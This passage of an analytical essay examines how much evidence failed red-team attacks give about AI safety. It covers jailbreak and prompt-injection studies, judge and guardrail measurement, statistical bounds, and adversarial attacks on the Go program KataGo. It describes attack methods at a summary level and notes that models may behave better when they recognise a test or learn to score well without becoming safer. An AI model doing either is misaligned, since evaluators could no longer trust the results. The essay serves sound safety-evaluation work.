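Jung and Szyller plant weaknesses, called canaries, in the training data to test the defence rather than the attack. They choose images that a model can barely tell apart from another class and relabel them as that class, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "dog". After adversarial training, they attack the canaries whose false labels the model has learned. An attack succeeds if changing each pixel by at most 8/255 makes the model give the true label again.

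In one experiment, canaries made up 1% of the training images, and the model learned the false labels of 67.40% of them. The attack restored the true label for 91.10% of those. On ordinary test images that the model had classified correctly, an attack with the same limit succeeded only 36.82% of the time. The attack needed no more than half the permitted change for 61% of the canaries.

The two percentages describe different sets of images and come from attacks with opposite aims, so 91.10% is not the defence's real failure rate. An ordinary attack makes a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly, while the canary attack pushes a misclassified picture of a cat back towards "cat", the answer that most of the model's training probably favours anyway. Jung and Szyller make no claim about the average image.

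One of their comparisons suggests that the false labels account for much of the gap between ordinary and canary attacks. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, ordinary attacks succeeded about 39% of the time and canary attacks 64%. When they chose both the images and the false labels at random, canary attacks still succeeded 52% of the time, although the model had learned fewer than a fifth of those labels. About half of the gap therefore remained when the images weren't selected for difficulty.

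The experiment shows that an average can hide differences between defences. The first model and the TRADES model had ordinary attack success rates within two percentage points of each other, but their canary results were 27 points apart. Such differences matter for security because an attacker can look for the places where a defence is weakest.

Jung and Szyller also tested two defences with certified robustness, meaning a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the output. For one of them, the average proved limit was about seven times smaller for canaries than for ordinary images. No attack succeeded within a proved limit, so the results did not contradict the guarantees.

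An outsider can't run this audit on a finished product, because it requires training the model again with the canaries included.

### Why language models are harder to test

Several of the warning signs depend on the limit $\epsilon$, which language models don't have. Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is also less useful for these models. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. One well-known gradient attack sends the model 256,000 queries to optimise a phrase of only 20 tokens (word fragments). A black-box attack could beat it even if the defence does not obscure gradients.

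Scoring is also harder, because someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that even people can struggle with this, since a non-expert may not know whether bomb-making instructions would work. Testers therefore often use another language model as a judge. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model, so that a strong attack is recorded as a failure. A developer could even get a perfect score by using the judge as an output filter, which would block every answer the judge would later mark as harmful.

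Testers may count refusals correctly but credit them to the wrong part of the system. Many chatbots have a filter in front of the model, called a guardrail, but the model has also learned to refuse some requests itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of refusal in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. A guardrail returns a fixed sentence when it blocks a request, so they could count its refusals exactly and attribute the rest to the model.

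Zhang and colleagues placed a guardrail, WildGuard, in front of two models and sent 100 harmful requests in each of several disguises, such as a programming exercise. The guardrail blocked 28 to 30 requests and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. When they sent the requests as pictures of text, the guardrail blocked none because it can't read images. In a third arrangement, they sent the model the disguised request but showed the guardrail the plain one. The guardrail then blocked 98 requests, which made up 99% of all refusals. No real defender would have the plain request, but the researchers found that several published testing programs make this mistake easy, because they don't distinguish between what the attacker sent and what the attacker wanted.

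The total number of refusals can hide how much a guardrail contributes. When 100 requests were sent as pictures, one system refused 91 with a text-only guardrail and all 100 with a guardrail that can read images. The text-only guardrail had blocked none of the requests and the other had blocked 99, though the two setups look about equally safe from the totals. The difference was clear with a model that refuses less. Picture attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that reads images.

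Developers should report the guardrail's refusals separately from the model's, along with the test results without the guardrail. Otherwise a buyer whose model refuses very little might rely on a guardrail that does nothing.

### Two tests of Claude Fable 5

In 2026, two groups outside Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and reported results that seem to conflict. A report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence confirmed 620 harmful answers (Franco, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

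| | Timm and colleagues | Franco |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 360, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives and cyberattacks | 7,826 in ten categories, including fraud, misinformation and child safety |
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques | Two methods that learn from the model's responses, one that makes a persuasive case for the request, and a set of fixed disguises |
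| What counted as a success | One attack that works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain | One answer that at least four of five judge models call harmful |
| Successes against Fable 5 | 0 | 620 |

Timm and colleagues broke publicly known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks. They combined these at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. They put the remaining attacks through a second round, then tried those that passed on all 72 requests in the domain.

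The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for the model Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's attacks included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set contained any for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes against Grok and Gemini make the failures against the other two models more credible, because they show that the attacks can find weaknesses, at least in less well-defended models.

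The report also estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Fable 5, so Timm and colleagues estimated a lower bound instead of an average. If a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

That figure seems to reflect the size of the search rather than the strength of Fable 5's safeguards, because the report gives the same lower bound for every domain in which a model had no universal jailbreak, including biology for Grok 4.5. The other dollar figures depend heavily on the method of calculation. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. A method in the full report that allows for near-duplicate jailbreaks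 gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first round. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting tested, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

The test leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is large by the norms of 2019. Their automated scorer also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a sample checked by hand. If that rate held for every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The sample included 200 responses from Anthropic and OpenAI models, but none was a real jailbreak, so nobody has measured the scorer's miss rate on those companies' models.

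Franco's study included two adaptive methods, the kind of attack that Timm and colleagues left out. These produced 570 of the 620 harmful answers. In one method, an attacking model tried several versions of a request and refined the most promising based on Fable 5's responses. It got a harmful answer to 5.02% of the 7,826 requests. The fixed disguises succeeded in only 0.04% of about 47,000 attempts, which fits with FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 using fixed attacks.

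These 620 answers do not show that a universal jailbreak exists. The adaptive methods tailored a prompt to each request, and Franco did not report whether any single prompt worked for most of the other requests. The subjects also differ, since only six of the harmful answers concerned cybersecurity and Fable 5 did worst on misinformation.

The two tests therefore bear on different claims. If Franco's judges were right about even one of the 620, then the claim that Fable 5 never gives a harmful answer is false. His percentages also provide a rate, but only for his attacks and his mix of requests. FAR.AI's test is evidence about how much effort a universal jailbreak takes in a few dangerous domains, and only for attackers who don't adapt. Anthropic's statement that bug bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours is a claim of that narrower kind, and Franco's results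 neither confirm nor refute it.

Franco's rates depend on the judges. Across the three Anthropic models he tested, the strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the apparent jailbreaks and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. For the two attack methods he used against all three models, the attack success rate against Fable 5 was 2.72% under his rule that four of the five judges must agree. It would have been 4.45% if one judge had been enough and 0.82% if all five had to agree.

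Attack success rates also depend on how often the model answers. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts with the adaptive search and the persuasive attack. When it did answer, the adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time, about the same as the 10.1% for the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's advantage against that attack came mostly from not answering. Fable 5 resisted the persuasive attack better even when it answered. That attack succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Opus.

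Neither result necessarily holds for the next version. On the same two methods, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 8.19%, three times that of Fable 5. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase, and he has not re-tested Fable 5 with that model.

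## How much does a failed attack prove?

A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the same attack would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a test result if the system is unsafe divided by the probability of the same result if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result should change nobody's mind. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly the result favours safety.

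### Five failed campaigns

Suppose the mail agent's developer hires testers to run campaigns, each a sustained effort to make the agent send a file to an unauthorised address. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one campaign succeeds if the agent is unsafe, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds if the agent is safe. The corresponding chances of failure are $1-q_1$ and $1-q_0$. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

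$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

$q_0$ is above zero because an outsider may call an agent safe even if it leaks extremely rarely, and because testers sometimes record a leak that didn't happen. The example here uses $q_0 = 0.05$.

How much five failed attack campaigns prove depends on how often the testers would have broken an unsafe agent. If they would have succeeded in only 13% of campaigns, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is $(0.87/0.95)^5$, or about 0.64, which is almost no evidence. If they would have succeeded in 84%, the ratio is $(0.16/0.95)^5$, or about 0.00014. An outsider who started with even odds should still think the agent 39% likely to be unsafe in the first case, but only about one in 7,400 in the second. The developer could report both results as five campaigns with no successful attack.

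These rates are illustrative. They come from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), where human testers succeeded against one model in 13% of test scenarios and an AI attacker in 84%. Nobody has measured such rates for campaigns against a mail agent.

A high $q_1$ doesn't help if $q_0$ is equally high, as it might be if the scorer counts harmless answers as breaks. When both are 90%, a failed campaign gives no evidence about which kind of system the testers faced. Kaur calculates that when $q_1$ is 90%, one failed campaign with $q_0$ at 10% is slightly stronger evidence than five with $q_0$ at 85%. An outsider therefore can't judge how strong the evidence from a failure is by looking at the attack success rate alone.

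Testers can estimate $q_1$ by running the same campaign against a system they know to be unsafe, such as one with a planted weakness. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such systems but almost never publish how often their testers break them. The estimate will be too high if the real system recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Measuring $q_0$ is harder, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is safe. An outsider who can't measure it can use the highest plausible value, which understates the evidence from a clean result.

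### Why a campaign counts as one trial

A campaign counts as one trial in the formula, even if it contains hundreds of messages. The formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only for independent trials, and a tester's messages aren't independent if he reads each reply before writing the next. If his whole approach is wrong, his hundredth message will probably fail for the same reason as his first.

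Kaur thinks developers are most likely to misuse the framework in this way. Suppose each of the five weaker campaigns contained 100 messages. If the developer kept $q_1$ at 0.13 but entered $n = 500$ instead of $n = 5$, the ratio would fall from 0.64 to about $10^{-19}$, making a nearly worthless result look conclusive.

A new trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and carrying nothing over. Even then, testers with similar training may all overlook the same kind of flaw. Suppose that one unsafe agent in ten has a flaw that no tester of this kind can find, and that a campaign breaks each of the other nine about 93% of the time. The average success rate is still 84%, but five failed campaigns now give a ratio of about 0.13 instead of 0.00014. Almost every unsafe agent that survives five campaigns has the hidden flaw, so only a different kind of tester could push the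 ratio below about 0.1.

The system under test can create the same problem. If it infers that it is being tested and follows one strategy throughout, every campaign measures that same strategy, and running more campaigns adds less evidence than the formula implies.

### Clean test sets and the rule of three

Many safety tests don't involve campaigns at all. The tester sends a fixed list of prompts and counts the failures, so each prompt can count as a trial if the prompts are independent. If the system fails on a share $p$ of such prompts, the chance that it passes all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly

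$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. Medicine uses it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that passes them all has a failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, meaning that a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. The result doesn't rule out any lower rate. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would pass the test 59% of the time.

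The table, based on Kaur's calculations, shows how quickly clean results become weaker evidence as failures become rarer. The last column gives the number of clean prompts needed to cut the odds of the stated rate, compared with a rate half as high, by a factor of 100.

| True failure rate | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 2,100 prompts | Passes 10,000 prompts | Clean prompts for a hundredfold shift |
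|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 921,028 |

A test of ordinary size works well for common failures. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the likelihood ratio for a failure rate of 1% against one of 0.5% is 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, since a system with the higher one should have failed about five times. But for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result gives a ratio of 0.77, which is weak evidence.

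The rule also assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises that when a study records no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

Test prompts may not be independent either, because writers often produce many from one template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research. If prompts come in families of $m$ and the results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$ (rho), the tester divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 150 independent ones.

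Published figures may not make clear what counted as a trial. In 2023, Anthropic reported that for four of 328 prompts, its model Claude 2 had given a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

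### How much evidence the stakes require

Whether a ratio of 0.64 or 0.00014 is good enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Let $L$ be the cost of approving an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Approval makes sense if

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{result}) \times L \;\leq\; P(\text{safe} \mid \text{result})$$

or, in other words, if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most $1/L$ after the test. Those odds equal the odds before the test, $O_0$, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The ratio therefore has to be no greater than

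$$\tau = \frac{1}{L \times O_0}$$

Kaur's example is a regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe approval 100 times as bad as a delay. The threshold $\tau$ is then 0.01. For the mail agent, meeting it would take three failed campaigns by the stronger testers or 53 by the weaker ones.

Even odds are too optimistic about a defence that relies on the model to recognise attacks. If only five in every 100 defences work, the invented figure from the earlier discussion of broken defences, the odds are 19 to 1 that a new one is unsafe. With the same costs, the threshold falls to about 0.0005, so the stronger testers would need five campaigns and the weaker ones 86. If the testers share the blind spot described above, no number of campaigns would be enough.

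Now suppose that the mail server blocks every file sent to an address outside the approved list, and the outsider's odds are 19 to 1 in favour of safety before any campaign begins. The threshold rises to 0.19, and five failed campaigns by the stronger testers would meet it even with the blind spot. Good reasons to trust the design can replace a lot of testing, though the outsider must justify those starting odds too.

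Fixed lists of prompts reach a practical limit when failures are rare. Testers may want to know whether a system fails at a particular rate or at half that rate. If they can run at most 100,000 prompts and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds of the higher rate against the lower one. Kaur concludes that developers should then stop asking for larger lists and rely on other evidence. A campaign that reliably separates safe from unsafe systems could still help, because its value doesn't depend on how often random prompts cause a failure.

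### The limit on proving very high reliability

Engineers met a similar limit when software began to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much testing it would take to show that a program met this standard.

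They assumed that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no idea what that rate is. If the program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%. To have the same chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion, which would take about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce that to 114 years.

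An observer who starts with a strong belief in the program needs less testing, but most of his confidence then comes from that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failure. He essentially has to believe it will run that long before he starts testing.

They then looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. One candidate was the track record of the method used to build the program. If all of the last ten programs built with it met the standard, and the observer knew nothing else, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%. Having separate teams each build a version helped less than expected, because the versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof could contain errors, and it applied to a formal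 description of the program rather than to the program in the real world. Combining these kinds of evidence supported stronger claims, but still fell far short of the requirement.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and rejected some readers' view that the earlier paper had set a fixed number. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But as a test gets longer, the main doubts shift from its length to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted.

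A developer can send a language model a million prompts fairly cheaply, but more prompts don't correct an automated judge that keeps missing the same kind of failure.

### Small rates and many attempts

As the example of 1,000 messages to the mail agent showed, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. In general, if each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

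$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of one AI attacker's direct prompt injections. If each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 10,000.

Real attempts are seldom independent, because some cases are easy to break and others resist almost every attack, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

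An attacker who learns from failure can instead succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the 15-round contest between AI attackers and AI agents described earlier, the success rate against the weakest agent reached 19%, while independent attempts at the first-round rate would have reached at most about 14%. Outsiders should therefore ask for success rates measured at several numbers of attempts, since nobody can reliably calculate them from the rate for the first attempt.

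An attacker can sometimes succeed just by repeating a question the model has refused, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small, openly available models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so a test with one answer per question would have rated the two models as equally safe.

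Taking 10,000 samples for every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut based on importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $k$ sampled answers, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. The real model gives that answer with probability $p(x_i)$ and the unsafe version with probability $q(x_i)$. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real model, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, it requires the model's weights,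 which outside testers of commercial systems seldom have.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

Importance sampling estimates the risk of questions that testers have already chosen, but a model in use may receive billions of others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst of these from a much smaller test.

They start with the probability $p$ that a given question produces the unwanted behaviour. Even if every answer in a test was harmless, some questions came closer to failure than others. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of questions that score above $\psi$, then among the highest scores

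$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. This is a straight line, so each tenfold increase in the number of questions should raise the highest score by about the same amount. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of questions expected in use.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their tests of worst-case misuse, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But they studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they drew both sets of questions from the same source.

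The forecasts were less accurate on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic messages people had sent to chatbots, and tried to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

This can happen when the test lacks a rare kind of input. In another of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to ordinary prompts can't predict how the model will respond to an optimised attack. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if common inputs reveal little about rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can solve the problem.

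They instead trained models to fail more predictably, which cut the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60. This worked on models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and on kinds of input included in the training. They also warn that a model may learn to score well without becoming safer.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that existing estimators of rare failures can be consistently biased, or can return zero when the true probability is very small but not zero.

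### An attacker chooses the inputs

The rule of three and the forecasts assume that the test inputs are a fair sample of what the system will later receive. That assumption fails when an attacker chooses the inputs.

Suppose one in ten million of the messages testers might write would make the mail agent leak a file. The agent would pass a test of 10,000 random messages 99.9% of the time, and testers could then use the rule of three to conclude, correctly, that its failure rate on such messages is below 0.03%. But an attacker who finds one message that works can send it repeatedly, and his success rate may be close to 100%. The test doesn't limit that rate because, as Kaur points out, a clean result on one set of inputs places no limit on the failure rate for another unless something links the two. There is no large public collection of real attacks that outsiders could use to check for such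 a link.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to answer a harmful question. Angell and colleagues tested models on harmful questions and on 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each, which another model wrote without attempting a jailbreak. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the most effective rewording raised that chance to 19%. An attacker can search for such wordings.

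Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on its environment, even without an attacker, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* explored whether engineers could treat security breaches like random system failures, but called the approach tentative and left important questions open.

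Campaigns avoid part of this difficulty because testers search for a weakness instead of sampling messages at random. But the result then depends on how the testers compare with the real attacker. If "unsafe" means that a superhuman attacker could break the agent, $q_1$ is the chance that one campaign by the hired testers would find a weakness such an attacker could use. Suppose $q_1$ is only 1% and the testers never record a false success, so $q_0$ is zero. Five failed campaigns would give a ratio of 0.95, and it would take 459 failed campaigns to reach the regulator's threshold of 0.01.

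## What can be learned when the attacker is better than any human tester?

Testers who would find only one weakness in a hundred have to fail hundreds of times before their failures are much evidence that a system is secure. A developer can learn more from each failure by using a stronger attacker, which in practice means an AI. People still did slightly better than automated attacks in 2025, but by July 2026 OpenAI had trained an AI that succeeded in far more test scenarios than people did. The clearest evidence about such attackers comes from the board game Go, where the programs under attack had been superhuman for years.

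### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures the other's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, published in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself, and it searches possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

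Researchers trained other programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each attacker played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with an early, weak version and moving to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. The attacker could find out how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't see the network's weights and could make only legal moves.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues added a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious flaw. This attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo estimated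 its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The ring attack won 97% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, whereas KataGo beats human professionals. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes him as an amateur. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. Without the attack, even the world's top-ranked player needs a head start. Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone advantage when he beat KataGo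 in an official game in July 2026, as Cheon (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*.

A system can therefore be superhuman at a task and still lose to an opponent who knows its weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this flaw. Other strong programs shared it. With no extra training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. According to Gleave and colleagues, the best human players would struggle to win 1% of their games against either program.

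### Three attempts to repair KataGo

Once the flaw was public, defenders knew exactly what to fix. The flaw was also simple enough for a novice to learn to avoid. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences against it and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already tried to defend against the ring attack by starting a small share of training games, from December 2022, from positions taken from it. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker, but new attackers still beat it. One used a bigger, more elongated ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, a setting that *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) calls "very superhuman". Another used no ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented KataGo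 from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The most thorough defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the attackers from all eight earlier rounds. The ninth attacker, trained against this final version, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. It had used about a quarter as much computing power as KataGo.

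In rounds five, six and eight, the new attacker did relatively badly against the version of KataGo it had trained against. A developer who stopped after round eight might have reported that the defence was working. But the ninth attacker beat those earlier versions too, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that those versions had been no more robust than the final one, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck on poor strategies.

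For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of neural network. KataGo's type combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. A ring attacker adapted to the new program still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

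Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two types. It lowered the ring attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games, so this tested the network only against a fixed attack. KataGo's retrained versions had also done well against the attack they were trained against.

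In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggested why the repairs kept failing. Fights around a ring of stones come in a vast number of variations, depending on the size of the ring, what is inside it and how many ways out each group has. They rarely occur when KataGo plays itself, so it has little chance to learn them. An attacker will probably find one or two variations that work and then stop looking, because it gets no extra reward for finding the rest. Fixing the weaknesses one attacker found therefore gives little evidence of how many remain.

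The defences did make attacks more expensive, which could support a cost claim. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But in some ways Go is easier to defend than the mail agent, because an attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, while someone emailing the agent can write anything.

### How success depends on the gap between attacker and target

Go shows what can happen with one kind of target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs of language models to look for a general relationship. The 29 targets included leading commercial models of the time. The attackers were openly available models, which the researchers first trained to stop refusing, because models with safety training usually decline to help with such tests.

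Each attacker tried to get harmful answers to 50 requests using four known methods of writing jailbreaks, with up to 25 attempts per request. The attack success rate was the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked, using whichever method did best. Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

Better exam-takers were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. What mattered most was the gap between the two. If the attacker's exam score is $a$ and the target's is $t$, the gap is

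$$g = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the attack success rate follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(kg+b)}}$$

The constant $k$ sets how steep the curve is and $b$ moves it sideways. An attacker far more able than its target succeeds on nearly every request. As the target's ability approaches and then passes the attacker's, the success rate drops quickly and then levels off near zero.

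Panfilov and colleagues used the median curve across their targets, with $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, to forecast how well human testers would do against future models. They assumed a human attacker would score 89.8% on the exam. The table gives their formula's results for that attacker and for a hypothetical AI attacker that scores 99%.

| Target's exam score | Success of a human attacker (89.8%) | Success of an AI attacker (99%) |
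|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 99% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 97% |
| 95% | 11% | 89% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 31% |

The human column suggests that models become harder to break as they improve, which is plausible because a more able model may be better at recognising what a request is for. But human testers' failures also become less informative. Against a target that scores 95%, human testers would succeed on only 11% of requests, while the stronger attacker would succeed on 89%. An outsider who saw only the human result would badly underestimate the risk from that attacker.

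Both readings can be true, because the curve depends on the gap between attacker and target, not on how capable the target is. If the two have the same score, the formula gives 31%, whether they are mediocre or superhuman. A more capable model is safer only against attackers that haven't improved as much, and attackers can use new models too. If human testers broke last year's mail agent and can't break this year's, the new agent may be safer against people but no safer against an AI of its own generation.

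The exam score is only a proxy for the abilities that matter. Playing strength would not have predicted the Go attacker's win, since it was a far weaker player than KataGo. Among language models, success at attacking correlated most strongly with scores on the exam's social-science questions, perhaps because persuading a model draws on similar knowledge.

Safety training can also make a target's resistance differ from what the curve predicts. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, although some of them refused harmless requests too. A newer model can be less resistant than its predecessor, as Claude Fable 5.1 appeared to be in Franco's tests.

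Panfilov and colleagues warned that their curve might not hold for models trained specifically to attack, because such training could make a model much better at attacking without raising its exam score. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a model of this kind.

### GPT-Red

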